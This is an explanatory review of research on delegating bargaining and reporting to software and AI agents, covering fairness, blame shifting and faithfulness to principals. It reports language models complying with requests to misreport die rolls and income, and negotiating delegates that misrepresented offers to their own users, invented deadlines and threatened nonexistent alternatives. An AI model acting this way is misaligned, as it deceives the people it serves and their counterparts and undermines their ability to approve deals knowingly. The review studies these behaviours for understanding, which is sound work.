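The third experiment is especially relevant to commercial delegates, because most customers can change their instructions at any time. The effect on cooperation evidently doesn't depend on instructions being final, even though the theory of commitment holds that an instruction is worth much less if the principal can revise it.

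Gratch said he was surprised by the findings. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), he explained that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to expect more selfishness. (People who act through others can sometimes shift the blame onto them.)

Some other experiments found similar results. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports that Chinese participants also cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance. Their choices were more mixed than in similar studies abroad, where many participants either always cooperated or always defected. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation also raised cooperation in an experiment on that dilemma.

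### What deciding beforehand might change

In 2016, de Melo and colleagues thought people gave their agents fair instructions to protect their own social image. An agent may represent its owner in many encounters, so a mean one could harm the owner's reputation. By 2018, they considered this explanation unlikely for their own participants, who were anonymous and knew they would meet each counterpart only once. They still found it plausible that reputation affects how people program agents in other settings. For example, a shop whose delegate haggles with thousands of customers has good reason to worry about its reputation.

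Their later explanation relies on social norms. A responder who answers on the spot considers only one offer, while one who fills in a list needs a rule that makes sense for every possible offer, and "refuse anything far below half" is an obvious one. The strategy-method experiment supports this account, since people became stricter once they had to fill in the list. But they also decided earlier than the others, and before they knew the actual offer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

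A related idea comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. Some researchers argue that this gives moral principles more weight relative to immediate gains. In the second experiment of 2018, participants felt more distant from their counterparts when they used an agent (3.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.70 without one). They also refused more bad offers, so distance didn't make them indifferent to fairness. However, de Melo and colleagues measured only how distant people felt, not how abstractly they thought, so the evidence for this idea is indirect.

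The 2019 study tested the role of short-term rewards more directly. Someone sitting in a hot car feels the heat that a person programming the car the day before would have to imagine. Similarly, a bad offer, such as three lottery tickets, could be tempting when it appears on the screen but easy to turn down when it is on a list of 21 possible offers.

These explanations are compatible, and each may matter more in some games than in others. Brandts and Charness found no effect of the strategy method in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because a general rule makes less difference when there are only two choices. The car experiments used a similar dilemma but presented the selfish choice as a physical comfort, so planning in advance could have removed a stronger temptation. That can't fully explain the effect, though, because it also appeared in the abstract version.

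### When designers made their agents more demanding

Other researchers have found that people make their agents tougher or more self-interested than they are themselves. Grosz, Kraus and Talman (2004) used a game called Colored Trails, in which players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board. The agents people designed were more demanding than people who played in person. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that when people programmed an agent, their decisions favoured themselves more and were closer to what game theory predicts. Manistersky, Lin and Kraus had people design trading agents for a series of tournaments and revise them between rounds of the series. Most designers changed their agents' strategies to do better, but the average score fell.

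Not all of this is selfishness. De Melo and colleagues say the participants in Elmalech and colleagues' study improved their problem-solving skills, and someone can play better without treating anyone worse.

It's also hard to tell whether a demanding agent is selfish. De Melo and colleagues have interpreted the Colored Trails result both ways. In 2016, they suggested that a concern for fairness might explain it, since people who care about fairness also refuse bad deals. In 2018, they listed it among the studies in which people programmed agents to behave less fairly. Their own phone negotiation is ambiguous in the same way. The clearest evidence that people become kinder to others through an agent therefore comes from the higher offers of 2016 and the cooperation in the car experiments, where participants who were fair or cooperative gave something up to benefit someone else.

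Still, several differences between the two groups of studies could produce a real conflict. One is the task. Trading chips over many moves is complicated, and a designer has to work out what will succeed before thinking about what would be fair. In the ultimatum game, though, an even split is obvious to everyone.

The incentives differed too. In a tournament, designers compete for the highest score, and they can see how their agents did and revise them. De Melo's participants in the ultimatum game made one decision for a small chance of winning $30 and had no rivals to beat. Refusing 2 or 3 tickets cost them very little. De Melo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes rarely determines whether such an effect appears. But tournaments also add competition and the chance to revise, so a useful test would be whether people keep giving fair instructions after seeing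 a greedier delegate earn more. The car experiments show that people adjust their programs to what others do.

The designers' training may matter as well. People who design agents for tournaments have to write working programs, and many are computer science students, who learn to treat such tasks as optimisation problems. De Melo's participants, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, needed no programming skills. They instructed their agents by entering a number, ticking boxes or responding to examples.

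The opponents were often different as well. In a trust game that Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld ran, people acting through agents trusted about as much as people acting in person, and took slightly more revenge. But agents played only against agents, and people only against people. De Melo and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison difficult, because people also behave differently towards an agent than towards a person. The 2016 offers suggest that the effects of acting through an agent and of facing one could cancel out. De Melo and colleagues also mention two other studies, on economic exchange and on parking, that found no difference between people's own decisions and those of the agents they had programmed.

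People often, but not always, give delegates fairer instructions than they would follow themselves. They tend to do so in simple games with an obvious fair or cooperative choice, when they decide once and are not competing for a ranking. Commercial bargaining often looks more like the tournaments, since firms can measure what each delegate earns and adjust the delegate in response.

### From tick boxes to prompts

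All the delegates in these experiments were simple programs. If people gave them fair instructions because filling in the form made them work through the cases, that fairness could easily be lost with a language-model delegate, which doesn't need a list of acceptable offers. Its principal can write "get me the best price you can" without thinking about what the other side would be left with or which offers would be insulting.

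The way a delegate collects its instructions might affect how fairly it bargains. An agent that interviews its principal could ask about particular offers, such as whether to accept $50 for the bicycle, or $60. De Melo and colleagues mention a study by Blount and Bazerman in which people showed more concern for fairness when they considered offers one at a time than when they saw the whole list at once. This kind of interview might work just as well with a language model, but that prediction is based on the older experiments and would need its own test.

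Having customers approve each message could have the opposite effect, because it brings back the on-the-spot decisions that planning avoids. The third car experiment suggests that being able to step in does little harm on its own. But its participants could leave their programs alone, while a customer who has to approve every offer faces temptation each time.

Suppliers also choose a delegate's default behavior. In the Chinese study, some participants started with a car that already made its own decisions, and they could change its settings. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports that participants' final choices were more cooperative when the car's initial settings were more cooperative. A firm that sells bargaining delegates could therefore make its customers' instructions fairer or greedier by changing the default.

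## Responsibility: when delegation makes selfish or dishonest conduct easier

Delegation can also make people less fair or less honest, because it lets a principal profit from an act that someone or something else carries out. With blame shifting, other people hold the delegate responsible for a bad outcome and treat the principal more leniently. With moral distance, principals feel less responsible themselves, so they feel less guilty about the same dishonesty. Moral distance can affect even a principal who is certain never to be caught, but blame shifting works only if someone can find out what happened and react.

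Both differ from choosing in advance, which made people stricter about unfair offers even without a delegate. If the bicycle's seller decides on Monday to invent a rival offer of $90 and tells the buyer about it on Friday, the seller has chosen in advance but has nobody else to blame. If the seller instead tells a delegate to get as much as it can, and the delegate invents the rival offer, the seller may get a higher price without deciding to lie.

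### Blame between people

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when principals hired agents, and in many cases got close to nothing. Principals tended to hire the agents who shared the least, so they could get selfish outcomes without having to ask for them.

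According to the literature review in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Gawn and Innes also found that some people who would have been generous when choosing for themselves became less so once they could delegate. But delegation does not always leave recipients worse off. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, perhaps because the least generous people prefer to stay in control.

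*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame in money. Students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40), in groups of one principal, one potential delegate and two receivers. The fair division gave everyone 5 points (15 francs). The unfair one gave the principal and the potential delegate 9 points each (27 francs) and the receivers 1 point each (3 francs). The principal could pick either division or make the delegate pick.

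In some groups, one receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair division. The last row comes from separate groups in which the principal could delegate the choice to a die but not to a person.

| Who or what chose the unfair division | Points taken from the principal | Points taken from the other player who gained |
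|---|---|---|
| The principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Most of the punishment moved to the delegate, and principals took advantage of this. When receivers could punish, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. Delegating also earned principals the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and receivers didn't learn to punish principals more.

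Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring responsibility as how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main experiment, 17% of principals chose the unfair division themselves, and 56% delegated the choice to people who then chose it about 40% of the time. Before anyone acted, the probability of an unfair outcome was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it only to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. If receivers had roughly these probabilities in mind, they would have put almost all the blame on the delegate.

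Blame shifting didn't make unfair outcomes more common in this experiment. When receivers could punish, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair division if delegation was possible, compared with 38% if it wasn't. Most delegates chose the fair division, either out of conscience or because they feared punishment themselves, and neither motive applies to a simple program.

### Can a machine take the blame?

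By the same measure, a program that follows exact rules should take almost no blame. If a seller programs a delegate to invent a rival offer, the seller's instruction already makes the lie certain. Blame is harder to assign when a language model has loose instructions, because observers might think the model, rather than the seller, made the lie likely.

People don't follow this logic strictly, though. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so principals who used the die should have received as much punishment as those who chose the unfair division directly. Instead, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for direct choosers in the same groups, so using the die still shifted some of the blame away from them.

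Evidence is mixed on whether people escape blame by delegating to AI. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But in the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than a human. A teammate isn't a delegate, so the result may not apply to a seller whose software makes false claims. Still, it suggests that principals can't count on avoiding blame by delegating to software.

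Bartling and Fischbacher mention an ultimatum-game experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which proposers earned more by using a human delegate whom they could pay to make unfair offers. Responders became more willing to accept such offers, possibly because a refusal would also have cost the delegate money. Responders would not have that reason to accept an unfair offer from a software delegate.

### Cheating through a machine

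The main evidence on dishonesty through AI comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In a standard test of honesty, participants saw die rolls and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60 cents.

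In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

- With explicit rules, they entered the number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training examples, they picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. The reports in these sets were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six.
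- With a broad goal, they set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, this fell to about 75% among those who gave it explicit rules, 50% among those who gave it training examples and 15% among those who gave it a broad goal. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same.

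The figure for goals should be read with care because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of classing people as honest or dishonest, and changing the labels on the dial made no real difference. But some participants may have preferred a middle setting, which would have made goals look more corrupting than they are.

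### Why vaguer instructions went with more cheating

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit makes a request that sounds respectable, and can get a false report from the program without writing down a lie such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". In a statement from the Max Planck Society, *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Köbis says people are more willing to cheat through machines "especially when they don't have to say it outright".

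The experiments clearly show that how people give instructions matters, since the researchers assigned the method at random and predicted the direction of the effect beforehand. The explanation is less certain because the methods also differed in how many options they offered and whether they mentioned profit. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but the answers showed no clear pattern.

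The researchers expected more participants in the second study to delegate when they could give instructions through examples or goals, but about half delegated whatever the method. This suggests that people may take advantage of a vague instruction when they have one, without seeking it out.

The moral distance that vague instructions create also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, a drop the researchers hadn't expected. People may feel less bad about setting one dishonest rule than about telling several separate lies, or filling in all six cases may make the most profitable pattern obvious. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

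Instructions in ordinary language gave results closer to explicit rules than to goals. In a third study, 390 principals wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model, and by their own account about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating. They didn't ask the model to cheat significantly more often than the human. However, they had to say how the agent should report the rolls, whereas a seller who writes "get me the best price you can" is stating a goal in ordinary language.

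Principals can also get a dishonest delegate without giving any instruction. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. Hamman and colleagues similarly found that principals hired the agents who shared least. A firm that picks the delegate with the best record on price might likewise choose a dishonest or selfish one without knowing how it got those prices.

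### Human agents refuse more often

The third study also tested what happens when a principal openly asks for a lie. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people and to language models. The people earned more if they followed the instructions. In a fourth study, the principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. The table shows how often agents obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible.

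| Task | Human agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | About 40% | About 95% |
| Declaring income | About 25% | About 60% |

The researchers swapped the instructions, giving the models requests written for people and giving people requests written for the models. The models still obeyed and many people still refused, so the models' greater obedience wasn't due to differences in how principals worded their requests.

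A human agent who refuses a dishonest request acts as a check on the principal, and these models were a much weaker check. Principals would therefore get more dishonesty from a model than from a person even if they asked both for the same thing. In the tax study, principals also asked models for slightly more dishonesty, intending them to declare 82.9% of the principals' income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

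Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the principal's own message. A bargaining delegate would need a similar ban on each kind of lie, such as inventing rival offers or misstating a deadline. Köbis told Scientific American that asking every user to write such bans isn't practical. A supplier could add some of them automatically, but only for lies it anticipated.

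The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024. Current models may well refuse more or less often, so the gap between explicit and vague instructions is probably a more lasting result than these percentages.

### Approving deception in a negotiation

*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) addresses bargaining more directly than studies of die-roll reporting, which involves no opponent. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Ten of the tactics formed a deception scale covering misrepresentation, withholding information and manipulative use of negative emotions such as anger.

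In the first study, 741 people imagined an important negotiation, such as buying a car or a home. Those who imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them approved of deception slightly more (4.17 on average) than those who imagined negotiating themselves (3.86). A second study with 173 people found a similar gap (4.00 compared with 3.74), but it wasn't statistically significant in this smaller sample.

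The word "deception" makes these results sound worse than they are. The scale includes hiding one's real bottom line, which many people would call ordinary prudence. In the first study, withholding information scored 5.09 on average, while misrepresentation scored 3.69. The negotiation was also imaginary, so the participants weren't deceiving anyone.

When people imagined bargaining in person, those who considered themselves experienced negotiators approved of deception more than those who didn't. Inexperienced people's standards changed more when they imagined using an agent, and they became about as willing as experienced negotiators to approve of deception. This fits the idea of moral distance, although Mell and colleagues didn't measure guilt or responsibility.

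In the second study, people with more negotiating experience also tended to describe that experience as more pleasant. But among people with similar amounts of experience, those who described it as less pleasant approved of deception more.

A third study created the experience instead of asking about it. Each of 190 participants set the tactics for an agent, negotiated for ten minutes over 20 items against another agent, and then set the tactics again. Some opponents were tough, opening with extreme demands and conceding slowly, while others made even offers throughout. None of them lied or withheld information. (*Welcome to the Real World*, a 2018 paper by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, is an earlier report of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.)

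Approval of deception rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after people negotiated with a tough opponent and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after they negotiated with a fair one. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the rise on its own wasn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a fair opponent makes people more honest than that a tough one makes them less honest. Whether the opponent was polite or rude had no reliable effect.

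Lucas concluded from this research that as people get used to agents, "their bidding might get a little less ethical" (USC Viterbi, *When Bots Do the Negotiating*, 2020). That would depend on the opponents they meet, and a single ten-minute negotiation can't show whether the change lasts.

### Reconciling fair and selfish delegation

In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people often gave their delegates fair instructions. The tasks in these experiments differed from the ones above in several ways that could explain why the results conflict.

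| Study | Who loses | What the principal specifies | Can anyone punish? | Can selfishness go unspoken? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Melo and colleagues, division games | A stranger | An exact offer, or an answer to every offer | Only by refusing, in the ultimatum game | No | Slightly higher offers, more refusals of bad ones |
| Hamman and colleagues | A recipient | Which agent to hire | No | Yes | Recipients get less |
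| Bartling and Fischbacher | Two receivers | Nothing beyond handing over the choice | Yes, in some groups | Yes | More delegation under threat of punishment, but no more unfair outcomes |
| Köbis and colleagues, rules | The researchers | A report for every roll | No | No | Honesty falls from 95% to 75% |
| Köbis and colleagues, goals | The researchers | A setting on a dial | No | Yes | Honesty falls to 15% |
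| Mell and colleagues, first study | An imagined opponent | Which tactics to allow | No | Partly | Slightly more approval of deception |

The best-supported explanation is how explicit the instruction must be, because Köbis and colleagues varied this within one task. It also fits much of the rest of the table. Someone who programs an offer of 3 tickets out of 20 has to enter the 3, but someone can hire a stingy agent without naming an amount.

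Mell and colleagues suggest, as a question for future work, a related reason why their results differ from de Melo's. A person who has to answer every possible offer may become more aware of fairness, while general tactics are easier to excuse. The die-roll results are some evidence against this, since participants who set rules also had to cover every case and still cheated more than people who reported for themselves. Mell's questionnaire also described the lies quite plainly, so people can approve of dishonesty that someone else has put into words, though the participants left the agent to decide when to lie.

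Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment is a good test of whether the possibility of punishment matters when people delegate to other people, but punishment can't explain the cheating in the die-roll task, where participants faced none. Moral distance is a better candidate there. In the division games, an explicit instruction left little room to avoid punishment or to feel morally distant from the outcome.

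Who bears the loss may also affect how people behave, but this is conjecture. Taking a few cents from a research budget may feel less serious than taking lottery tickets from another participant. In the tax study, the victim was more sympathetic, the Red Cross, and some principals still asked for cheating. But that study differed from the die-roll task in too many other ways to show whether the choice of victim made a difference.

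The experiments also had different starting points. When 95% of people are honest without a delegate, delegation can hardly make them more honest. In de Melo's experiments, people who made offers themselves gave away about 6 of 20 tickets, which left ample room for delegation to make offers either fairer or meaner. Honesty and fairness are also different standards, since a seller might want an even split but be willing to bluff about a deadline.

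A direct test would combine the two lines of research. Participants in an ultimatum game could either program an exact offer or set a dial between "split evenly" and "maximize profit", with a stranger receiving the offer in both cases. If having to state an exact offer restrains selfishness, participants with the dial should offer less. Letting some of the strangers punish would show whether participants also expect the machine to take the blame.

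## Faithfulness: how closely a delegate follows its principal's wishes and character

Because a language model has to interpret its instructions, it can get some of its principal's wishes right and others wrong.

A principal can tell a delegate what they want, such as a quick sale rather than the last $10, and how hard to bargain, including how high to open and when to walk away. They can also pass on personal habits, usually without meaning to. If someone selling a bicycle tends to apologise when asking for money, an apologetic prompt could lead the delegate to concede too early. A delegate that followed the seller's wishes but ignored this habit would serve the seller better than one that copied the seller exactly.

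A delegate's tone is a poor guide to how hard it bargains. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes Therapist 2.0, an entry in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. Its author told it to build rapport above all else, but also to use whatever it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. Some wishes concern only tone, as when one employee in Anthropic's Project Deal asked for a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

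### One model, hundreds of authors

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people who bargain through the same model get much the same deal, using the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer's delegate and another for a seller's. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their playbooks.

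Each participant earned a bonus equal to the average surplus their two delegates won, divided by 1,000, so even splits in both roles would have paid $2. Imas and colleagues gave everyone this same goal so that the results would reflect differences in how people pursued it, not differences in taste. The design probably didn't remove the influence of taste entirely, because someone who liked even splits could ask for them at a cost of about a dollar.

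Most of the detailed figures come second-hand from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. eLLMo sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter. eLLMo reports that 299 people wrote instructions, while 304 others bargained directly in real time, each as a buyer or a seller.

*Agentic Interactions* measured dispersion mainly by the variance in how the two sides divided the surplus, which was 16.5% higher with delegates than in direct bargaining. Because variance averages squared distances from the mean, this corresponds to an increase of only about 8% in the typical distance, such as from $1,000 to $1,080. The paper says only that outcomes were "if anything" more dispersed, so the safer conclusion is that sharing a model did not make outcomes more alike.

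About 35% of direct deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of deals between delegates. eLLMo attributes this to weaker norms of fairness, but an exact even split also requires both sides to settle on the midpoint. Two people can notice that the midpoint is $20,000 and agree on it, while two delegates with different playbooks may miss it even if neither playbook's author wanted a lopsided deal.

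### Separating the author from luck

A good price for one delegate could reflect its author's instructions, a weak opponent or chance. To separate these, Imas and colleagues ran each delegate against many counterparties. Suppose, in a much smaller version, that Ana and Ben write sellers, Cara and Dev write buyers, and the sellers gain the following amounts:

| | Cara's buyer | Dev's buyer | Seller's average |
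|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's seller** | $3,000 | $1,600 | $2,300 |
| **Ben's seller** | $1,800 | $1,600 | $1,700 |
| **Buyer's average** | $2,400 | $1,600 | $2,000 |

On average, Ana's seller gains $300 more than the overall average, and sellers who meet Cara's buyer gain $400 more. Adding these "fixed effects" to the overall average predicts a gain of $2,700 when the two meet. The actual gain is $3,000, so the prediction is off by $300, as it is in the other three cells. Squaring and summing the deviations shows that the delegates' principals account for about 74% of the variation in this table. The other 26% reflects chance and how particular delegates interact.

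eLLMo reports that differences between playbook authors accounted for about 73% of the variation in the real experiment. This is strong evidence that the text of the instructions mattered, since the delegates knew nothing else about their authors, but weaker evidence about the authors themselves. Each author wrote only one playbook per role, so the author effect also includes lucky phrases that the same person might never write again. Asking each author for several playbooks would show how much of the 73% is stable.

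Part of the variation in results seems to reflect differences between the participants. Their measured characteristics explained 16.9% of it, according to Imas's slides on the experiment. eLLMo lists demographics, the Big Five personality traits, attitudes to risk and delay, negotiating experience and a test of careful thinking among these characteristics. By comparison, embeddings of the prompts (numerical summaries of their wording) explained 63% of the variation.

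Gender and personality were among the traits that predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from direct bargaining. Women who sold the car in person did worse than men, but women's delegates did better than men's delegates at selling it. Different people sold in person and through delegates, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular woman would gain by delegating. It does suggest that a delegate takes on something from its author other than how that person bargains directly.

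### Skill with words and unintended habits

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to give an AI agent instructions that match one's goals. They found that this ability varied a good deal and that personal characteristics predicted it. eLLMo attributes all of the variation that the measured traits left unexplained, roughly 83%, to machine fluency. This overstates the role of machine fluency, because the unexplained variation also includes luck and unmeasured traits. eLLMo also reports that people instructed buyers more effectively than sellers, but the underlying model may just be better at buying.

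Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an employment contract because neither can cover every situation. An employer can fill some of the gaps by paying for good results, but a language model earns no commission, so its principal can rely only on the prompt's wording. They call the resulting danger "specification hazard". In eLLMo's example, a seller who writes "get the best deal possible" may get a delegate that avoids conflict or closes quickly. The seller may never find out, because the delegate still brings back a deal.

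People's writing habits can also affect advice outside bargaining. IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* describes a working paper in which MIT and Stanford researchers collected money questions from 952 American adults, put them to GPT-5.2 and simulated a lifetime of following the answers. Women's questions led to $59,890 less wealth by age 60 than men's, a gap of about 4%. Women asked more about debt and safe deposits, and men asked more about stocks. Some of these women may have preferred safer savings, in which case the advice reflected their wishes rather than their writing habits.

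The same researchers also found that the model's advice depended on the writer's stated gender. They randomly added "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to questions that revealed nothing about who had asked them, and the model recommended holding less stock when the question said "I am a woman." In tests of advice on diversified funds, the wording of women's questions explained 0.96 percentage points of a 1.50-point gap, and the gender label explained the rest. If a bargaining delegate did the same, principals who wrote identical instructions could get different deals because of their gender.

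### What a five-minute chat leaves out

In the car experiment, everyone knew exactly what a good result was. Most principals have more complicated wishes, which a delegate has to discover. Anthropic's Project Swap, the book-trading experiment published in September 2026, measured how well a delegate could learn them from a five-minute chat. Employees in six offices took part, each with a book to give away. Clubic, a French technology site, reports 201 participants.

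The 61% match between the agents' rankings of ten books and their principals' own means that they typically agreed on about 27 of the 45 pairs, roughly five more than guessing would give. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Even so, the agent had the order wrong for more than a third of the pairs. (A perfect score may not be possible anyway. People who rank books they haven't read are guessing too, and might give a somewhat different order a week later.)

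Errors like these can spoil a trade even when both agents bargain perfectly. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its principal will prefer the book it gets in return. If each belief has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the other, both people gain in only about 37% of such swaps, and both lose in about 15%. Real trades should turn out better, because an agent has most reason to swap when it ranks the new book far above the old one, and it is less likely to be wrong about a large difference.

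Anthropic similarly concluded that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market as a whole fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the others also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions did affect their behavior. But the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on average, while agents running on Claude Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

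The score uses the ranking Claude inferred from the chat, not the one the person gave. This is a sensible way to compare agents as traders, because it judges each by what it was trying to get. But if Claude inferred the ranking wrongly, an agent could get its first choice and score highly with a book its principal doesn't want. The 0.12 points are therefore a gain in trading skill, and the gain in people's enjoyment may be smaller.

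### When the principal stays involved

One remedy for missing information is to let the delegate ask its principal. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. Without a user, the delegate received a written description of its principal's preferences and limits and bargained alone. With a user, it had to learn them in a private chat, could ask more questions during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the users.

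Only one side had a user in each negotiation, and the researchers compared that side's payout with what it earned without one.

| Game | What the delegates negotiated | Average change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | The division of $100, over several turns | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An hourly rate and the length of a contract | +19.2% |
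| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | The division of food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | The division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The average gain was 13.7%, and almost two thirds of it came from the first two games. Having a user made no clear difference in the last two games, where the parties value the items differently and can gain from good trades. Delegates with users also made more extreme opening offers on average, which helps when the parties are only competing over money. In Deal or No Deal, they opened less aggressively than they did without users.

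The delegate earned more only when the user contributed. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared (−0.3%). The gain was 7.0% when the user participated fully in the first conversation and sent stock replies after that. About half of the benefit therefore came from a good initial conversation and the rest from staying involved. This result is encouraging for agents that interview their principals, but the simulated users knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them. Project Swap's participants couldn't have given such precise answers about ten unfamiliar books.

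Part of the gain may also have come from having a second capable model look over the deal. The delegates weren't simply borrowing a stronger model's judgement, since those that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra itself still gained 9.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant, and it did much worse with a user in the service contract game. The design doesn't show what would happen if both sides had users. In a simple sale, whatever one side gains on price the other loses, so much of the advantage might cancel out.

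Having a user also made the delegates less honest or less accurate. The rate of misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. For example, a delegate might threaten to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. In 14.3% of games, delegates misled their own users or put unjustified pressure on them. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. Another gave its user two minutes to object before it closed the deal, although the game had no time limit.

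The baseline for this misconduct towards users had to be zero, because a delegate with no user has nobody to mislead. The rise in misconduct towards the other side is more surprising. It remained when users sent only stock replies, and after Pan and colleagues allowed for conversation length. This misconduct wasn't associated with higher payouts, so the delegates were probably not deceiving people as part of a winning strategy. Some cases look like mistakes, such as when a delegate described an increase from $10,800 to $11,000 as an increase of $1,000. Another language model classified the transcripts, and it may also have made mistakes.

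For a principal, the false reports are the most serious problem. The users in this experiment saw only what their delegates told them, not the messages between the two sides. A person who approves a deal based on a false report has not really approved it. Showing the principal the other side's actual offer would prevent this error, and services such as CarEdge already make that possible by letting customers review every message.

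A delegate also needs to know when to consult its principal. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is drafting negotiation standards for its agents and has consulted law firms about how they represent clients. One question is when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Anthropic has also considered a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would establish what the principal had authorised, but it would not cover anything the principal did not think to include.

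### Why authorship mattered more for cars than for books

eLLMo attributes 73% of the variation in the car experiment to the people who wrote the instructions, while the choice between ruthless and cooperative instructions moved the Project Swap score by 0.02 points. Instructions also made little difference in Project Deal, where, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports, aggressive sellers got higher prices only because they asked for more at the start. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two main studies varied and measured different things.

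| | *Agentic Interactions* | Project Swap reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The same one for every delegate in the main comparison | Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, among other changes |
| Instructions | Hundreds of playbooks, which participants wrote and tested | Ruthless or cooperative, which Anthropic wrote |
| What the delegates traded | A car, with $4,000 to divide | One book for another |
| Outcome | Each side's share of the surplus | A score from Claude's ranking of the books |
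| Reported effect | Share of all variation due to authors | Average difference between groups |

A factor that doesn't vary in an experiment can't explain any of the variation in its results. In the main car comparison, every delegate ran on the same model, so the model's share of the variation had to be zero. Project Swap included a large difference between models. If half the agents are in each of two groups and the groups' averages differ by *d*, that difference contributes *d*²/4 to the variance. With equal groups, the gap of 0.12 between models would contribute 36 times as much as the gap of 0.02 between instructions. If every agent had run on Opus, the instructions would have accounted for a larger share of the variation without having any more effect.

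That can't be the whole explanation, because according to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference" to the car results. Perhaps haggling over a single price doesn't take much skill. An agent in a book market has to find a suitable partner among many and persuade them to swap, which gives a stronger model more chances to do better.

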